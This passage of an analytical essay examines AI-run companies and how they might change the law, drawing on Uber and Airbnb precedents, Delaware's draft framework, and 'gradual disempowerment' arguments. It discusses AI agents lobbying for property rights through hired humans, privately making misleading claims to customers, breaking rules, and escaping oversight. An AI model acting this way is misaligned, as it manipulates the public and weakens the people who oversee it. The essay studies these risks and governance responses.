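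Company law is mostly state law, and legislators would decide whether to create a form like the AIC, so two more of the conditions hold. State control can also hurt AI-run firms, because a state that welcomes them may still keep them out of particular trades. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a Delaware law, in effect since April 23, 2026, that bars AI agents and other nonhuman entities from being licensed as nurses, physicians or physician assistants. Delaware's draft for AI-run companies is dated less than six weeks after that law took effect.

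Most AI-run firms have no older business to protect, and a company with $300 in the bank has little to lose from a fine. But prosecutors can charge its owner, as Utah charged Kalshi's founders. The AI-run firms with public results have little money for a long campaign to change the law, so they would depend on their owners or investors to fund it.

The weakest point of AI-run firms is probably their users. An AI agent can write to every customer and has each one's address, so it has better contact with users than most companies do. But Barry and Pollman say that mobilizing users also depends on how often they use a service and how much it matters to them. Someone who buys brake cables once a year is unlikely to write to a legislator about the shop. Barry and Pollman also warn that people who meet through a middleman may start dealing with each other directly. Customers with their own shopping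 agents might be even less loyal, because the agents could switch to a cheaper shop without asking them.

AI-run firms may also struggle to find sympathetic people to speak for them. Barry and Pollman borrow an old explanation of American states' restrictions on liquor sales, in which Baptists gave the laws a moral purpose and bootleggers profited from them. They describe Uber and Airbnb as bootleggers who created their own Baptists by running advertisements about drivers behind on the mortgage and hosts caring for elderly parents. Google's self-driving cars were harder to present this way because people feared they would eliminate jobs. A firm with no staff has no workers to feature in its advertisements, and its opponents can point to the workers it replaced.

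The rules that block AI-run firms are not especially unpopular either. Many people resented taxi shortages long before Uber, but few voters have ever been annoyed that a company needs a human director. Most Americans also want AI safety rules, so a politician who kept the human-director requirement would probably lose few votes.

An AI-run firm also depends on other businesses that can cut it off. It needs a bank or payment company, and pressure on banks worked well against online poker. Unless it runs its own model, it also needs a provider that will keep selling it access. Downloading an open model reduces that dependence, but the firm still needs a computer to run the model on, and if it rents one, it depends on another company.

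It may matter more than any of this that an AI-run firm is easy to replace with one that has a human nominally in charge. Uber could not afford to comply with the existing rules, but an AI-run shop can often comply by paying one person to own it and sign its forms. If a state banned AI-run firms, customers would have little reason to fight the ban, because they could buy from a shop that looked the same and had a human manager. The firm's owner would also have little reason to fight it if a nominal manager satisfied the law.

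### An illustration: growth against enforcement

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-run firm starts with 1,000 customers and becomes too hard to ban at 500,000, roughly the number DraftKings claimed in New York. The firm's customer base has to double about nine times to get there. If it doubles every *d* months, the firm has 1,000 × 2^(t/d) customers after *t* months. The next table shows how long it takes to reach three thresholds.

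| Customers at which a ban becomes too costly | Doublings needed | If customers double monthly | If they double every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 months | 17 months |
| 500,000 | 9.0 | 9 months | 27 months |
| 5,000,000 | 12.3 | 12 months | 37 months |

If a regulator takes 18 months to act, the faster firm reaches 500,000 customers nine months before the order arrives, while the slower one has only 64,000 when it does. The slower firm would have to double its customers at least every two months to reach 500,000 in time. It would just reach a threshold of 50,000 by then, and the faster firm would reach even 5 million.

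Neither firm reaches 500,000 if the regulator acts after six months, but both do if it takes three years. For a firm that doubles monthly, each extra month of delay helps as much as halving the threshold would.

In practice, enforcement delays vary widely. Utah got Kalshi to leave less than four weeks after charging it, while New York took more than a decade to effectively enforce its limits on short-term rentals. Firms can also lengthen the delay. Barry and Pollman note that dragging out a lawsuit gives a company time to grow, and DraftKings and FanDuel kept operating while they fought New York's order.

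An AI-run firm in Delaware's sandbox would have no head start, because the committee would rule on it before it existed. The Secretary of State could also suspend it later on reasonable grounds to believe it was about to break the law. An ordinary LLC run by an AI agent might have a head start much longer than 18 months, because officials may not learn about it until someone complains. Its owner could delay this further by splitting 500,000 customers among 500 small companies, each of which would attract less attention. But the customers would not think of themselves as a group until someone told them they were one.

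The arithmetic also assumes steady doubling, which no firm keeps up for long. After 18 monthly doublings this one would have 262 million customers, close to the number of adults in the United States. Nor is a large number of customers enough by itself to protect a firm, as the poker sites and 23andMe found. For an AI-run shop that people could easily replace, the threshold might be far above 500,000 customers, or no number might be enough.

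### Who would ask for the change?

The law could change because human owners campaign for AI-run firms, because governments invite such firms, or because AI agents pursue the change themselves. The evidence for these three routes differs greatly.

Human owners have the best record of changing the law in other industries. The managers of Uber, Airbnb and Coinbase all spent heavily on politics and won at least some of what they wanted. There is little evidence so far for AI-run firms. The closest example is Norm Ai, which is helping to develop Delaware's framework, but it sells services and is not an AI-run firm or the owner of one. Norm Ai's chief executive and Delaware's Secretary of State argue in Fortune that new legal forms usually meet resistance and then spread. They cite the modern corporation, the series LLC (which divides one company into parts with separate debts) and the public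 benefit corporation (which commits itself to a social purpose as well as profit). All three forms succeeded, which weakens the argument, because a fair test would also count forms that legislatures rejected or that nobody used.

Invitation by governments is the route to acceptance with the best evidence for AI-run firms at present. Delaware and Argentina have both competed to attract these firms, most of which did not exist yet. Delaware adopted the resolution that started its sandbox project within a month. According to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), the resolution had its first action on June 25, 2025, passed a House vote the next day and got the governor's signature on July 23. Delaware News quotes a state senator, Stephanie Hansen, as saying the plan would put Delaware "ahead of other states". In September 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised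 the United Nations and business groups in New York that AI companies would have limited liability, the Chilean news site El Mostrador reported.

Governments have also recognized machines for publicity. Chesterman describes how Saudi Arabia gave "citizenship" in 2017 to a humanoid robot called Sophia, which was essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. He thinks that if one state gave AI systems real legal personality, others would probably recognize it. But he argues that all states should refrain for now, because personality could let people avoid liability by shifting it to an AI system that owns nothing. Delaware's draft avoids part of this problem, because the company is the legal person and must hold some money.

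An invitation can also fail if legislators reject it. Even a successful one may not be useful immediately, as the LLC's 11-year wait for a tax ruling showed.

No documented case shows AI agents seeking a change in the law on their own initiative. ClawBank's Manfred formed a company, but did so under existing law. In the persuasion experiments, AI got people to sign petitions, but researchers chose the goal. Arbel and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an agent with almost any long-term goal needs money and computing power, so a secure legal right to hold property would be useful to it. That makes it plausible that a capable agent would lobby for such a right.

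An agent that did try would still need people. Under Delaware's draft, an agent could not own an AIC, so it could not form one for itself. Only legislators could change that rule. The agent could hire a human lobbyist to approach them, and outsiders might not be able to distinguish its campaign from one a human owner had ordered.

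## Is this way of changing the law acceptable, and what would it do to human control?

Scholars still disagree about whether Uber should have ignored the taxi rules, though many of its users are probably glad it did. The scholars' arguments apply differently to AI-run firms. Some researchers also worry that people could gradually lose control of the law as AI takes over more of the economy.

### The case against breaking the law to change it

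In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*, the business ethicist Robert Hughes argues that regulatory entrepreneurship is usually wrong in a democracy, even a flawed one. He uses the term for openly breaking rules in order to make them unenforceable, a narrower definition than Pollman and Barry's. His argument starts from the premise that every business expects other people to leave its money, buildings and equipment alone, and owns most of these things only because of the law.

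He thinks business regulations belong to the same system because they set the terms on which competitors may use their property. Suppose a bar sells alcohol to teenagers and takes customers from the bar next door, which checks ages. The first bar has violated its rival's legal right to compete only with businesses that follow the rules. A parent in Pennsylvania who gives a 20-year-old a glass of wine at home also breaks the law, but takes nothing from anyone. So a firm is being unfair if it ignores its competitors' legal rights while expecting them to respect its own.

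A firm could answer that it breaks only unjust laws, and does so to get them changed. Hughes accepts the claim of injustice only when nobody could reasonably defend the law, as with racial segregation. As for breaking laws to change them, he points out that a few people can defeat a rule that depends on voluntary compliance. If 10 percent of a city's residents ignored its limits on short-term rentals, and officials could not catch them without intrusive surveillance, the other 90 percent would lose their say over those rentals.

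He concludes that a firm must obey a regulation if it relies on large or complex property rights, if well-informed people can reasonably defend the regulation, and if the firm can seek a change through the political process. People may still defy a process so corrupt that regulators write whatever the highest bidder wants. Citizens whom officials ignore may also break an unjust law, but a company that can hire lobbyists does not have that excuse. He gives a 2014 French law as an example of a rule with no honest defense. Under that law, Uber-style services could not show customers where cars were until they booked, and drivers had to return to base between rides unless they had another booking.

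Philadelphia is a harder case for Hughes. The agency that regulated taxis there had a reputation for patronage, and a Republican governor had appointed most of its board, though the city was mostly Democratic. Hughes allows that Uber may have been justified in starting UberX in 2014, when it was unclear whether the taxi rules applied. He thinks Uber should have stopped in 2015, when a court ruled that the rules applied, and asked the state legislature for a new law. The legislature legalized the service in 2016, which he takes as evidence that it would have listened earlier. That is weak evidence, because by then Uber had spent two years building a following in the city. A stronger point is that Uber had already hired a former senior aide to Barack Obama in 2014, so it could hardly claim to have no political access.

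### The case for it

In *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, the law professor Michael Kang doubts that the public would have had much say without the lawbreaking. Few people knew how their city regulated taxis, and officials could have blocked ride-hailing before anyone tried it. By operating first, Uber let people judge the service from experience and made officials decide in public whether rules from the 1930s still made sense. Kang calls this a "quasi-referendum".

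Miami-Dade County had some of the strictest rules. Passengers had to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and pay a high minimum fare. Uber and Lyft operated there anyway and, according to Hughes, paid about $4 million in fines. In January 2016 the chairman of the county commission, a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it to leave. Uber emailed its customers asking them to write to the commissioners. The chairman withdrew the bill within days, and by May the services were legal.

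The public can also turn against a firm. Bird and Lime left rental scooters on the sidewalks of American cities without permission and reached more than 10 million rides within a year, but many residents found the scooters a nuisance. When the companies shut down their scooters in Santa Monica and asked riders to rally at City Hall, officials did not give in. Kang thinks New Yorkers likewise learned from experience what they disliked about Airbnb.

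He admits that the argument works only where elected officials enforce the rules, so it would not have helped Napster. He also denies that these companies resemble civil rights protesters, because the companies are rich and break the law for profit.

Wen and colleagues give him some support, since they found that states where ride-hailing companies mobilized their users also adopted stricter safety rules. But in a real referendum both sides can campaign to every voter, whereas a company chooses which users to contact and what to tell them. Austin held a referendum on ride-hailing and the companies lost, but the Texas legislature overruled the result a year later.

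The legal scholar Abbey Stemler (2018) calls this kind of campaign "platform advocacy" and considers it a threat to democratic debate. Platforms such as Uber and Facebook ask their users for support directly, but she is more troubled that they also exploit users' irrational behavior. The laws they win can strengthen their hold on the market. The mayor's staff could at least open Uber's app and criticize its "de Blasio" option, whereas an AI agent could make a different misleading claim to each customer in private. Experiments suggest that AI agents can talk people into signing petitions.

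The dispute between Hughes and Kang depends largely on whether people could have tried the new service lawfully. A city that permits a limited trial gets the experience Kang values without the unfairness Hughes objects to. Kang's argument is stronger where officials refuse even a limited trial.

### When software breaks the law

Hughes and Kang wrote about firms with human managers, but Hughes's argument also applies to the AI-run bicycle parts shop, which, like any shop, needs other people to respect its bank balance. It is harder to say who has done wrong when the shop's agent breaks a rule. Hughes blames Airbnb for illegal listings because it could easily have removed them and chose not to. An owner who reads the agent's reports and lets it carry on is in the same position. An owner who only glances at the balance once a month can honestly claim not to have known, so the owner's duty would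 have to include checking.

Punishment would also work differently for AI-run firms. Uber treated Miami-Dade's fines as a cost of doing business. Prison is a stronger threat, but LoPucki points out that it cannot deter a program, and the same is true of disgrace. The scooter companies eventually tried to repair their reputations because they wanted to stay in the same cities, but an online shop that few customers know by name could close and reopen under a new name.

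Arbel and colleagues think the threat of losing money could be enough to deter an AI agent from breaking the law. The agent needs computing power to run, so it has a reason to avoid damages that would leave its company unable to pay for it. This could work even if the agent feels no fear, as long as it pursues its goals competently. The argument is plausible for a rich company that expects to last. It is less convincing for a company with $300 in the bank, or for one that can earn more by breaking the law than it is likely to pay in fines.

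### How people could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger danger, which could arise without anyone breaking the law. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers, who can refuse orders, and citizens who mostly obey the law willingly. Companies need employees, and customers with wages to spend. If AI did most of this work, people might still vote and shop, but those in charge would have less reason to care what people wanted. This could happen without any AI system planning it, as companies and governments adopted AI to keep up with their rivals.

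Applied to AI-run firms, the argument has five steps, with very uneven evidence.

1. **Owners hand decisions to AI agents.** This has begun, mostly in small shops and experiments. People still make the main decisions at large companies.
2. **The firms become rich.** There is no public example yet.
3. **They use their money to change the law.** Companies with human managers have often done this, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of influence on policy and public attitudes. Money also fails quite often, as Airbnb found in New York. Nobody has documented an AI-run firm trying.
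4. **The law comes to suit machines better than people.** AI already drafts contracts and analyzes legal documents. Kulveit and colleagues think it could also come to write laws and decide cases, until people could not follow the rules without an AI's help. So far there are only hints of this, such as Wyoming's DAO law, which requires an organization to identify its programs publicly but not its members.
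5. **People can no longer reverse the change.** This is a forecast. The closest evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue, where governments need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

New Jersey's antitrust laws of 1913 are a partial test of the last step. The state passed them although it relied largely on corporate fees for revenue, then repealed most of them after companies began choosing Delaware. Depending on corporate money did not stop the state from regulating companies, but it made the regulation expensive to keep. New Jersey also still needed its residents' labor, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are worried about governments that would no longer need it.

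### Could a legal form for AI keep people in control?

In reply to this worry, Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps, the AI-run companies they propose, would keep each agent's conduct traceable to human owners. If the law made A-corps compulsory, businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities, and might share the liability if they did not. A public registry could also show the limits of an agent's authority, such as a $10,000 cap on the commitments it can make.

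They also point out that without A-corps, much of the profit from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs. A-corps would benefit from trade and a stable legal order, so they would have a reason to act together against any that went rogue. Above all, people would still have the vote, and could use it to ban AI from critical industries or to let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of good conduct.

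Those powers are useful only if officials are willing to use them, and rich A-corps could lobby officials not to. Competition among A-corps would not prevent this. Uber and Lyft were rivals, but they campaigned together in Austin, and three delivery companies joined them to pass Proposition 22. Thousands of A-corps could share an interest in low taxes and loose licensing.

Kulveit and colleagues see a risk in taxing A-corps to support everyone else. If most people lived on taxes from AI companies, they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their own taxes.

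Rich industries do not always get the laws they want. The crypto industry spent heavily on elections and still did not get its preferred market-structure law. Registration would also let investigators trace a campaign to the A-corp that paid for it and to that company's owners. Voters would then be more likely to know who was trying to influence them, but they would still need politicians willing to resist such campaigns.

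### Where governments could step in

The earliest time to act is before customers depend on AI-run firms. Barnett argues for early action on the most advanced AI systems because public dependence and company lobbying will make later restrictions harder, and there may be no clear warning before it is too late. He thinks company influence can be reversed but dependence is difficult to reverse. AI-run shops are much less dangerous, so there is less reason to hurry. Acting early also means acting on little evidence, and a bad rule can last for decades. American cities limited the number of taxis during the Depression to protect drivers' incomes. Hughes notes that by the time Uber arrived, investors owned most of the permits and leased them to drivers.

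A sandbox with an end date lets officials gather evidence while the firms are still small, so that no firm becomes too big to ban during the trial. Delaware's draft also excludes individual customers. This protects them, but ordinary people would learn little about whether they want such firms, and Kang sees that learning as the main benefit of letting a business operate. The state also has to pay for supervision, and companies that have invested in a trial will probably lobby to extend it.

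Requiring an answerable person would bring back the threats of prison and disgrace. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes an AI running an operating company inside a holding company that people control and that is ultimately liable. A pilot version using European limited companies is in development. Having people check what the AI does would add wages and slow the firm down, but without real checks the firm is just paying someone to take the blame. Brensing warns that responsibility becomes a formality when the responsible people no longer make the decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies in that direction. Officials could reduce the problem by testing whether the named person can stop the firm, instead of accepting a sworn statement, as Delaware's draft does.

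Limits on political spending would start to apply once the firms had money. In the United States, *Citizens United* prevents governments from capping what a company spends on its own election advertisements. A state could try to create AI-run companies without the power to spend on politics, but courts might not allow it. Even if they did, the owners could still spend the profits on politics in their own names. The restriction would also make it harder for a firm with a fair complaint about a law to make its case.

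Requiring labels on AI-written advocacy would be cheaper, and it would help officials decide how seriously to take 20,000 similar emails. But an official might ignore a labeled letter from an honest person who used AI because they write English poorly. Anyone willing to invent senders would also leave off the label, and customers who wrote their own letters after an agent persuaded them wouldn't need one. Officials would probably learn more from a rule that made campaigns reveal who organized and paid for them.

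A government that acts alone may also lose business to others. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because the more economic value a limit gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Delaware and Argentina are already competing for AI-run companies. A state that wants stricter rules should probably apply them to any firm that sells to its residents, wherever the firm is registered. To avoid the rules, a firm would then have to give up those customers, which is harder than registering elsewhere.
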